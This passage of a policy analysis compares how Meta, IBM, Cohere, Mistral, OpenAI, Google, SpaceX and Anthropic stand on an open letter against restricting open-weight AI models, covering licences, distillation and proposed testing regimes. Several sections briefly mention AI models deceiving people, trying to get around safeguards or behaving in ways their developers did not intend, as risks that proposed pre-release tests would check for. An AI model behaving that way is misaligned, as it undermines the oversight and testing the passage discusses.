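Cohere's other interests are less clear. If Washington banned published weights, Cohere could still deliver models directly to customers for private installation. It might even benefit from a ban on Chinese models. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, so a bank can install one without paying Alibaba but would have to pay Cohere for Command A. The letter doesn't mention Chinese models, so Cohere could sign without taking a position on its cheapest competitors. If the letter had defended those models by name, Cohere's support would be fairly strong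 evidence that it was acting on principle.

### Mistral's open and closed models

Mistral became known in 2023 for publishing strong small models under Apache 2.0, but it then became more restrictive with its larger ones. It launched Mistral Large as a closed model in February 2024, and in July it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a research licence that required businesses to pay. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, was also closed, although customers could arrange to run it on their own machines.

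In December 2025 Mistral published Mistral Large 3, then its largest model, with 675 billion parameters. Its Apache 2.0 license lets any company, including the cloud companies that compete with Mistral's own service, use the model commercially without paying. In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that Kitson describes as a challenge to Chinese dominance in open weights.

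Mistral gives up more with these releases than Meta or IBM would with a similar model, because it has no advertising business or large software division to support it. It earns money from hosting, private installations and help with adapting models. European governments and companies also value a supplier that isn't American or Chinese, and published weights reassure them that they can keep using a model if Mistral is sold or changes its prices. Mistral has had to keep some models closed to sustain this business, but it no longer reserves the weights of its largest general model for paying customers.

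### How the four companies answer the questions

| | Meta | IBM | Cohere | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it oppose a ban? | Yes, on foreign models too | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What weights does it release? | A small model freely and a large one with limits, but not its best | Its main Granite models, for commercial use | Command A, for non-commercial use | Mistral Large 3, for commercial use, but not every model |
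| Does it support mandatory tests that cover open models? | Prefers its own tests | Opposed licences for AI in 2023, but accepts the EU's code | Accepts the EU's code | Accepts the EU's code |
| How should the law treat distillation? | Protect ordinary use and target unlawful extraction | The same | The same | The same |

Meta has taken the clearest position on a ban, and it goes further than the letter. In an essay published with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg wrote that restricting access to foreign open-source models was not "an effective solution". He wanted Washington to make it easier for American developers to compete, for example by reducing their disadvantages in training data.

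The European AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose a systemic risk, even if the weights are open. In 2025, IBM, Cohere and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply, but Meta refused. Signing is some evidence that the three companies were willing to work within a system of required testing, though it doesn't mean they would welcome a similar American law. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules while the EU was drafting the act.

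Meta tests its models under its own framework. Zuckerberg said in August that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds. It published detailed results with the weights but said the full evaluation report would follow "soon". Outside experts therefore couldn't study it while Meta could still keep the weights private.

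None of the four has clearly said how the law should treat a paying customer who trains a competing model in breach of the terms of use. Meta's early Llama licences banned people from using the models' answers to improve other language models, but its licences since July 2024 have allowed this if the new model's name starts with "Llama". Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to help train its next model. IBM trained an early Granite model on answers from Mistral's Mixtral, which Mixtral's Apache licence permits. Meta and IBM would therefore have reason to oppose a law that treated all distillation as theft.

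Of these four signatories, IBM has the releases that best match the letter, because businesses can use its main models freely, though this costs IBM little. Mistral's releases also match it well, and the company put more of its income at risk by publishing Large 3. Meta's match it only in part, because Meta has published a valuable model since July but keeps its best ones closed. Cohere's match it least, judging by Command A. The letter promises that start-ups will be able to build on open models, but a start-up can't sell a product built on Command A without making a deal with Cohere.

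## OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which sell closed models and signed

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX keep the weights of their best models private and charge people to use them, but all three signed the letter, which asks the US government not to restrict developers who give comparable models away.

Axios points out that if open models win, AI will become more like a commodity, which could reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban on Chinese models would have eased some of that pressure, so OpenAI, Google and SpaceX seem to have signed against their own interest.

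OpenAI's signature is the hardest of the three to explain, because the company has no other large business to rely on if the price of AI collapses. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and SpaceX has rocket and satellite businesses.

### What OpenAI said before it signed

Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. The article doesn't say that either had asked for a ban. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that should let the United States evaluate new models quickly and get the best tools to cyber defenders. The spokesperson added that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". OpenAI had not explained how the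 framework would work, including what should happen to an open-weight model that did badly in an evaluation.

Other reports from July make OpenAI sound less friendly to open models. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly warning Washington about Chinese open-source models and lobbying for government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that used to be xAI. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

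On 23 July reporters in New York repeatedly asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a possible ban on Chinese models. He said that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini, who was at the meeting, concluded that Brockman did not support a ban but noted that he never said so outright. Brockman had reason to be careful with the administration, as he had given $26 million to a political group that supports President Trump.

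On the day the letter launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in response that he wanted the United States to win "both in open source and proprietary models" and was "glad to see this", Greenberg reports in *Tech CEOs Defend Open-Weight AI Models to Lawmakers*. OpenAI's name was on the live list about a day later.

OpenAI does not appear to have explained its signature. TechRadar reported that the company had "quietly" signed, but included no statement from OpenAI. Altman's post is the closest thing to an explanation, and he wrote it before OpenAI's name appeared.

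OpenAI's warnings don't necessarily conflict with its signature, because it can want officials to act against Chinese developers and still oppose a general ban on publishing weights. Altman's post is consistent with both positions, since he hoped for an American victory in open source and did not defend Chinese models. The letter doesn't mention China, so OpenAI could sign it without withdrawing anything it had told officials. OpenAI would have found it harder to sign the start-ups' letter to Trump, in which they asked him to leave Chinese models available.

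In *Thoughts on "Open" Models*, Siegler was not convinced that OpenAI fully supported the letter, given what it was apparently doing behind the scenes. That doubt is reasonable. If The Information's account is right, OpenAI was asking officials to worry more about Chinese open models in the same month it signed.

### gpt-oss, and what OpenAI has kept closed

For years OpenAI published very little. Fortune (2025) reports that one of OpenAI's reasons for not releasing open models was that Chinese companies would use the technology to improve their own. This argument weakened in January 2025, when DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model, although there were signs that DeepSeek had trained it partly on OpenAI's outputs.

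Soon afterwards, someone asked Altman on Reddit whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. Altman said in his answer, which Willison reproduces, that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

By the spring OpenAI was planning its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, gave commercial reasons in a post quoted by Willison (2025). Start-ups and developers wanted to retrain models for specialised tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data. The July letter listed much the same benefits.

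OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The numbers are their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, the larger one matched o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on the main benchmarks and could run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes. For the final stages of training, OpenAI used a process similar to the one it had used for o4-mini.

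OpenAI had launched o4-mini less than four months earlier and was still charging for it, so this release put some income at risk. But the company launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, two days after the release. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI was not giving away its "crown jewels", the training data and methods behind its most advanced models.

In October 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss retrained to check text against a safety policy written by the user. They are useful for moderating a website, but releasing them did not bring OpenAI closer to publishing a frontier model.

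Signing the letter does not seem to have changed this. OpenAI's list of releases has nine entries from 9 July to 4 November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and none is described as open-weight. The list covers only one category of announcements, so it could omit a minor release, but a major open model would probably appear. Meta published two sets of weights in the same period. When OpenAI signed, gpt-oss was almost a year old, and the company's closed models have improved much since then.

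### Google's Gemma models

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that he was "very happy to support this on behalf of Google". He said Google had long benefited from open source, contributed a lot to it and consistently offered open-weight models through its Gemma family.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also endorsed the letter, calling for a "strong and secure open ecosystem". According to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026), he cited four of the company's contributions:

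- JAX, a programming library for training models
- Transformers, the network design behind most current language models
- AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins
- Gemma, with more than 300 million downloads

Google has a strong record of sharing its AI work. Its researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. But publishing research is different from releasing weights, and Google has become more careful with its most valuable work. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it kept the code and weights private. Six months later it released the code, but made the weights available only to academic researchers for non-commercial use. Gemma also has far fewer users than downloads, because one developer or automated system can download the same model many times.

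Google has kept the weights of its main Gemini models private. It also makes Gemma, a separate family of smaller models built with the same research. Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has up to 27 billion parameters. Google's terms allow businesses to use it but prohibit certain uses, such as generating malware.

SmarterX, a consultancy, says Google typically waits 12 to 18 months before publishing the weights of a former frontier model. Google has published Gemma models, not old versions of Gemini, so the figure makes more sense as an estimate of how far Gemma trails Gemini in ability. Google's technical report gives this reading some support, describing the largest Gemma 3 as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had announced 13 months earlier. But this is only one comparison, and Google chose the benchmarks. Google risked little by releasing Gemma 3, because it launched the much stronger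 Gemini 2.5 Pro the same month.

Google's signature is also less puzzling than OpenAI's because Google rents out computing power and so shares some of Microsoft's and Amazon's reasons for signing.

### Hassabis's plan to test frontier models

On 14 July, before the letter, Hassabis published a position on AI safety in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed an American standards body for the most capable models, based on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the SEC would oversee the new body too.

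The plan would work in stages.

1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a passing level for each. Any model that reached those levels would count as "Frontier-class". The body would raise the levels as AI improved.
2. Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to test whether the models could help with hacking or biological attacks. It would also look for signs that they deceived people or tried to get around their safeguards.
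4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

AI companies would provide most of the watchdog's money, which creates a conflict of interest. Hassabis wanted independent experts and representatives of the open-source community on the board, and according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted independent members to hold the majority. In a serious situation, the watchdog could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

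Hassabis wrote that the rules could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". Less capable models would be exempt.

This exemption would probably cover Gemma, which is well behind the frontier. The tests would apply to Gemini, but if it failed, Google could add filters to its service and try again. Some competitors that wanted to publish a frontier model's weights might never pass, so the rule could ban them from doing so.

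Hassabis also did not explain what deployment in the American market would mean for a model that anyone can download. Officials could stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model that had failed the tests, but they would find it much harder to stop an engineer from downloading it from a foreign website. Hassabis expected developers to work with the body on serious flaws discovered after release, but that would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

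Hassabis's plan is consistent with the letter, because the signatories oppose only "premature" restrictions and he wanted the tests to become compulsory only once they had been shown to work.

Several industry leaders, including Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised the proposal, according to The Information. Two days after the proposal was published, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on regulation. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release and supported a body with the power to limit access to models it considered too dangerous. On this issue, OpenAI and Google were closer to Anthropic than to many of the letter's other signatories.

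### SpaceX and the older Grok models

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, supported the letter before his company did. On launch day he shared Huang's post and wrote, "This has my full support. Jensen is right," according to The Next Web. He later shared Zuckerberg's post about open source and commented, "Overwhelming support for open source." He did not discuss the letter's requests or say how they would affect Grok.

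xAI had published full-size models after it finished with them. In March 2024 it released the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. It had launched the model about four months earlier and announced a successor, Grok-1.5, eleven days after the release. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, which Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year. Musk also said then that Grok 3 would become open source in about six months, which would have been February 2026. xAI appears to have missed that date.

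OpenAI and Google have published small models that they trained to be released openly, whereas xAI published its former flagships. An old flagship is often less useful than a new small model. Grok 2.5's files take up about 500 gigabytes, and the model needs eight powerful chips to run. A business could get similar or better results from gpt-oss-120b, which came out the same month and needs only one. xAI was already selling Grok 4 by then, so publishing Grok 2.5 put little income at risk.

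SpaceX continued to launch new models as paid products. Two weeks before the letter, it was about to open Grok 4.5 to the public by giving customers access, not by releasing the weights, according to Sina's *马斯克：SpaceX AI将向公众开放Grok 4.5* (2026).

SpaceX may also have an interest in how open models affect demand for computing, because it rents out chips. AI Tool Briefing's *OpenAI Files for IPO*, a blog post, says SpaceX's prospectus disclosed payments of $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic to use chips at Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built. If so, SpaceX was earning at a rate of $15 billion a year from a competitor. Like Nvidia, it would gain from more demand for computing, whether for open or closed models, but lose if free models cut too deeply into a large customer's income.

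Musk has another reason to favour openness in public, since it lets him keep arguing that OpenAI abandoned its original purpose. He co-founded OpenAI and later sued to undo its conversion into a for-profit business. Fortune (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case in May after a jury found that he had sued too late. He may also believe what he says, since he has supported open models for years.

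### Why would a seller of closed models sign?

None of the three companies has published the internal discussions that led it to sign, but their interests and conduct support some explanations better than others.

The companies could sign with little risk to their sales because the weights they publish don't compete with their best products. The long gaps between gpt-oss and GPT-6, between Gemma and Gemini, and between the published and current Grok models support this explanation. Sales figures showing that few customers had moved from the paid models to the free ones would be better evidence, but none of the companies has published any. The explanation is also incomplete for OpenAI, which worries more about losing customers to Kimi K3 or a successor than to gpt-oss. It explains why OpenAI can call itself a supporter of open weights, but not why OpenAI would sign a letter that could help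 keep its competitors' models available.

Forlini suggests OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer, and there is some evidence for this. The administration asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company made "many changes" after talks with officials. That came soon after Anthropic had to withdraw two models under government pressure.

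This worry could outweigh the benefit of a ban on Chinese models. In an invented example, a developer sells $3 billion of AI services a month, and each new flagship model raises its monthly sales by 10 per cent. If officials delay four flagships a year by one month each, the developer loses $1.2 billion in sales. If a ban would raise its sales by 3 per cent, it would gain about $1.1 billion a year, so it would be slightly better off with neither the ban nor the delays. This comparison matters only if a ban makes delays to American models more likely. It might, because officials who have used a power once tend to find it easier to use again, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI reasoned this way.

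OpenAI's other actions count against the idea that it feared government control in general. It lobbied to bring more companies' models under review. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Altman also talked with the White House about building tools to slow AI development, and wanted the government to control them. OpenAI may dislike sudden, unpredictable intervention and still want a formal system that applies to its competitors too. The explanation is even weaker for Google, given Hassabis's proposal. It could fit SpaceX better. The Information says some of the competitors that OpenAI wanted to include in the review preferred the government to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, but the report does not make clear whether SpaceX was one of them.

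OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported in June that the listing could come as soon as the autumn and that OpenAI had missed internal revenue targets. PitchBook (2026) put OpenAI's share of business spending on language models at 27 per cent, against 40 per cent for Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had reason to want a good reputation with developers and business customers, many of whom like open models.

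This motive is plausible but explains little about who signed. Anthropic was also preparing a share sale and did not sign. Google has been a public company since 2004, and SpaceX's shares already had a ticker symbol by 8 July, before the letter. Investors might also prefer OpenAI to protect its profit margins. An email from an adviser recommending signing would be good evidence for this motive, but no such evidence is public.

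A public prospectus would help show how much OpenAI fears free models, because a company selling shares must tell investors about serious threats to its business. OpenAI filed its draft confidentially, and no public version appears to have followed. In an earlier financing round, it gave investors a document with a long section on risks. According to a CNBC story carried by Newsfilter, the document highlighted OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for money and computing power. Fahrutdinov's summary of the same story adds geopolitics and lawsuits. Neither account mentions competition from open-weight models, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI was unconcerned, because reporters choose a few risks from a long list and most such documents include a general warning about competitors.

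Pressure from other companies fits the timing better. Siegler writes that OpenAI and Google joined almost at once after they "saw the weight behind this movement". Signing also ended the reports of their absence. Siegler also considers whether the organisers deliberately left them out. This is quite likely for OpenAI, since the New York Times reported that executives behind the campaign saw the company as an opponent. Dated invitations would settle this, but neither side has published any. Pressure is a poor explanation for SpaceX, because Musk endorsed the letter within hours.

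Some of the support is probably sincere. Google has published important research for many years, often when competitors could profit from it. Altman expressed regret about OpenAI's closed approach a year and a half before the letter, though just after DeepSeek had embarrassed American developers. xAI released the weights of its first flagship model while it was still a young company trying to catch up. The best evidence of sincerity would be a release that clearly cost one of these companies money, such as the weights of a model that many customers were still paying for. OpenAI came closest with gpt-oss, which matched a model it was selling, but that was a year before the letter.

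OpenAI most likely signed because doing so had few downsides, ended its awkward absence from the list and didn't conflict with its lobbying against Chinese models. Google had similar reasons, but its cloud business gave it more to gain, and its history of open research makes its support more believable. SpaceX's signature mostly reflects Musk's views and his rivalry with OpenAI.

### Where they stand on bans, testing and distillation

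| | OpenAI | Google | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it oppose a ban? | Yes in general, but not clearly for Chinese models | Yes in general, but might bar frontier models that fail a test | Yes, though without details |
| What weights does it release? | gpt-oss, for commercial use | Small Gemma models, for commercial use | Old Grok flagships, the latest with more restrictions |
| Does it support mandatory tests that cover open models? | Supports outside tests, but has not explained the rules for open models | Yes, for frontier models after a voluntary period | No clear position on an American requirement |
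| How should the law treat distillation? | Protect ordinary use, but act against Chinese copying | Protect ordinary use and target unlawful extraction | The same, though its own licence is strict |

OpenAI's support for testing has limits. On 21 July it endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI safety that lacked key provisions of the stricter version Anthropic had supported. Those provisions required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply.

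OpenAI and Google both signed the full code of practice for the EU's AI Act in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the evaluation of the most capable models. Musk also supported a California bill in 2024 that would have required developers to test very large models, but the governor vetoed it. His support suggests that he accepts some compulsory testing, but neither he nor SpaceX has said how it should apply to published weights.

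All three companies have an interest in protecting their closed models from distillation. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' answers to build competing models. In February 2026 Google reported an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts and described such extraction as theft of intellectual property. Google also relies on ordinary distillation, training Gemma partly on the outputs of its own larger models.

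The risk to open models depends on how broadly lawmakers define theft. Open-model advocates warn that treating distillation as theft could restrict even models that developers built independently, Axios reports. A small developer might be unable to prove where all its training data came from, and cloud companies might refuse to host its model as a precaution. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have not said how they would prevent this.

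The licences show more clearly what each company allows. Anyone may use answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss to train another model, because its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't forbid it. The Grok 2.5 licence bans people from using the model or its answers to train other general-purpose models, except for modified versions of Grok itself. The letter praises distillation, but a start-up that distilled Grok 2.5 into its own general-purpose model would breach SpaceX's licence.

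## Anthropic, which did not sign

Anthropic sells access to closed models, as OpenAI and Google do, but it still had not signed the letter after both of them had. On Monday 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the company's critics in a statement on its website. He agreed with much of the letter, disputed part of what it says about safety, and wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

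Anthropic most likely did not sign because Amodei disagreed with part of the text, but he did not say outright why, and it is unknown whether the organisers invited the company. Anthropic had time to sign, because Microsoft kept adding names for about another week. Amodei was also willing to sign joint letters. Fortune (2026) reported that in early June he signed one with Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, asking Congress to require screening of synthetic biological materials. He signed another the day after his statement.

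### Two dangers and three measures

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since using them costs nothing beyond the computing power. He worries about more capable models, which he says pose two dangers.

He thinks the greater danger is that an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. That government could train such a model in secret, so he thinks it doesn't matter whether the weights are public. The second danger is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself behaves in ways its developer did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones for this second danger, wherever they come from, because the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw them.

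A ban on Chinese models in American companies would do little about either danger. The Chinese army would still have its models, and the people planning attacks are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses". Amodei wants three other measures:

- The United States should not sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
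- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes these as chokepoints that determine how powerful open models can become. Under Amodei's plan, a start-up could still download Chinese models, but those models would be weaker if the first two measures worked.

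Amodei's programme predates Kimi K3. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, five weeks before K3 came out, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for tighter chip controls and for compulsory testing modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

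He is less convincing when he says open weights don't matter to the first danger. That may be true of Chinese models, but a foreign army can also download American ones. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. This is an obvious argument against publishing the best American weights, and the statement doesn't discuss it.

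The London law firm Mishcon de Reya objects to the first danger altogether in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The firm points out that Anthropic sells to the American government, so Anthropic's complaint must be about AI in the wrong state's hands. The firm thinks this may be correct as American policy but "is not a safety argument". That is a little unfair to Amodei, who also worries about his own government. In the June essay he proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and limiting mass surveillance. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over those two uses of Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

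### The letter and the statement compared

| The letter's claim or request | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Open weights widen access to AI | Agrees |
| They strengthen competition | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| They give customers more control | Agrees |
| Targeted measures should deal with unlawful distillation | Agrees, and says he proposes the same |
| They help people develop safeguards | Doubts that this is necessarily so |
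| They help defenders | Doubts that defenders necessarily gain more than attackers |
| Closed models can fail unseen, and relying on a few of them is risky | No direct answer |
| Government should fund more computing and shared training assets | No direct answer |
| Government should avoid "premature restrictions" | Opposes a ban but wants mandatory tests |

Amodei's two objections are to stronger claims than the signatories made. In the text that Nvidia and Microsoft published, the signatories write that openness "may be" an important path to safety and that open models "broaden defensive capability". They never say that openness necessarily improves safety, or that it helps defenders more than attackers. But their conclusion that prohibition is the wrong response depends on something close to the second claim, because it would be hard to support if open weights helped attackers much more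 than defenders.

On safeguards, each side is right about a different stage. Researchers can learn a lot from published weights. The former White House technology adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Anthropic benefits too. The tools it released in 2025 for tracing how a model reaches an answer ran on small open models from Google and Meta.

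Getting a safeguard into use is harder. People running open-source software want its flaws repaired because the flaws endanger them, but an attacker running a model that will help with an attack prefers the old version, and the developer can't make anyone replace it. The letter's comparison with open-source software therefore fails for attackers. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a possible way round the problem. Broadly, such methods try to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can leave out when publishing the rest.

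He does not answer the letter's warning about closed models. Mishcon de Reya thinks the Hugging Face breach supports that warning, because closed weights did not prevent the attack and OpenAI took around ten days to notice that its own models were responsible.

### Would openness help against a biological attack?

Amodei's main example is a pandemic. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. He had made the same point in a footnote to the June essay.

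He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and delivered Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence. The history supports him in part. Scientists designed an early vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first one about eleven months later. Most of that time went on trials and manufacturing, and vaccinating the population took much longer. Better AI would speed up the design, which was already fast, more than the later stages.

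The signatories apply their argument about attackers and defenders to cybersecurity and do not mention biology. A programmer can send a fix for a security flaw to millions of machines in a day, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly. The vaccine example doesn't refute what the letter says about hacking, but it shows that the argument can't cover every danger.

Biology also has fewer defenders than cybersecurity, which helps Amodei's case, although he doesn't say so. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories are few enough for an AI company to check and approve, but almost every organisation has computers to protect, and no company can vet them all. Keeping a biologically dangerous model closed would therefore hinder defenders less than keeping closed one that is good at hacking.

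There are two objections to his argument. The first is that an attacker needs laboratory skill and materials as well as advice. If synthetic DNA companies had to screen orders, as Amodei and the other chief executives asked in June, some attacks would fail whichever model the attacker used. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes such screening, along with surveillance for new pathogens and stockpiles of respirators, and notes that these measures work wherever a threat comes from. They would not catch an attacker who could manage with ordinary materials.

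The second is that one developer's restraint may not give defenders enough time. Suppose a defence takes 36 months to prepare, and an American company keeps a dangerous model closed. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable one six months later, defenders have had only six of the 36 months they need. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China as well.

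He wants "rigorous pre-release testing" to settle such questions. Testing would answer them only in part, because it can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task but not how many people will try, or how quickly hospitals and vaccine makers will respond.

On hacking, Mishcon de Reya cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggests that a model's distance from the frontier in dangerous abilities matters more than whether its weights are open. The firm thinks the argument for restriction becomes much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at offensive security.

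### Regulatory capture and commercial interest

The accusations came mostly from investors. After OpenAI and Google signed, David Sacks wrote that the whole industry "save for Anthropic" supported open-source AI and that Anthropic would not stop "until they kneecap open source", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark said that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model start-up 01.AI, said it was "far more interesting" to see who hadn't signed than who had.

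Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a large company gets the government to adopt rules that hurt its smaller competitors more than itself. For example, a hypothetical $5 million safety evaluation would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Amodei replies that the rules would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this "the right structure" but adds that AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

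The exemption answers the charge as it applies to small companies, but it doesn't help Meta or Alibaba, which publish some of the models that compete most directly with Claude. They could easily pay for an evaluation, but they might not be able to publish a model that failed it.

Gurley's point is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on. Companies were complaining about their AI bills before the letter. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an early investor in Anthropic called the cost of Claude a risk worth watching. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were just as good.

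Anthropic's later results don't show that customers left in large numbers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent in three months. Mowshowitz considered that disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blamed a poor run of Claude models and stronger competition, particularly from OpenAI.

Anthropic's legal form gives it some freedom to put other aims before profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. But the founders will hold just over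 half the votes on most other matters, and they own shares whose value depends on sales of Claude.

Positions that Anthropic takes against its own commercial interest are the best evidence of its motives. Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models while admitting that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. This is only modest evidence in his favour, because much of Silicon Valley already opposed the ban and his other measures would also hold back Chinese competitors. His support for testing is stronger evidence, because his proposal would let the government block a Claude model, which would cost Anthropic far more than it would cost a cloud company.

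Of Anthropic's complaints, the one about distillation is most clearly tied to its own losses. Both Axios and Mishcon de Reya note that the company is awkwardly placed to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The judge in that case had found that training on books could be lawful but that Anthropic's building of a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic now makes a similar, reasonable distinction about its competitors, calling distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objecting to fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms.

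### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June

The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency because of a dispute six weeks earlier. Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. The White House pointed to a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. On 12 June the government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't practically check every user's nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide for nearly three weeks. The Next Web calls this the first American export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips.

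Anthropic said the order was disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. It also warned that if officials treated other developers the same way, none of them could release a new frontier model. About 100 cybersecurity leaders then signed an open letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, a day after the order, and cited the shutdown as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach.

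According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued in June that restricting one model does not remove a capability that other models have, and takes it only from people who obey the rules. Supporters of open weights make the same argument about a ban on Chinese models. The Next Web's article criticised Anthropic for saying nothing. It appeared on the same day as Amodei's statement, evidently before it.

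The statement removes most of the inconsistency, since Amodei uses much the same reasoning against a ban. The remaining difference is between selling access and publishing weights, which The Next Web itself offered as a possible defence. Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controlled. It could add filters, close accounts or, as it proved, turn the model off for everyone. No government order could have turned off a model whose weights were on thousands of computers.

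The same episode, in June, also supports the letter's warning about dependence. Customers who had built products on Fable lost it for weeks through no fault of their own, a risk that a company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines doesn't face. A government can use the same control that lets a developer stop an attacker to cut off everybody else.

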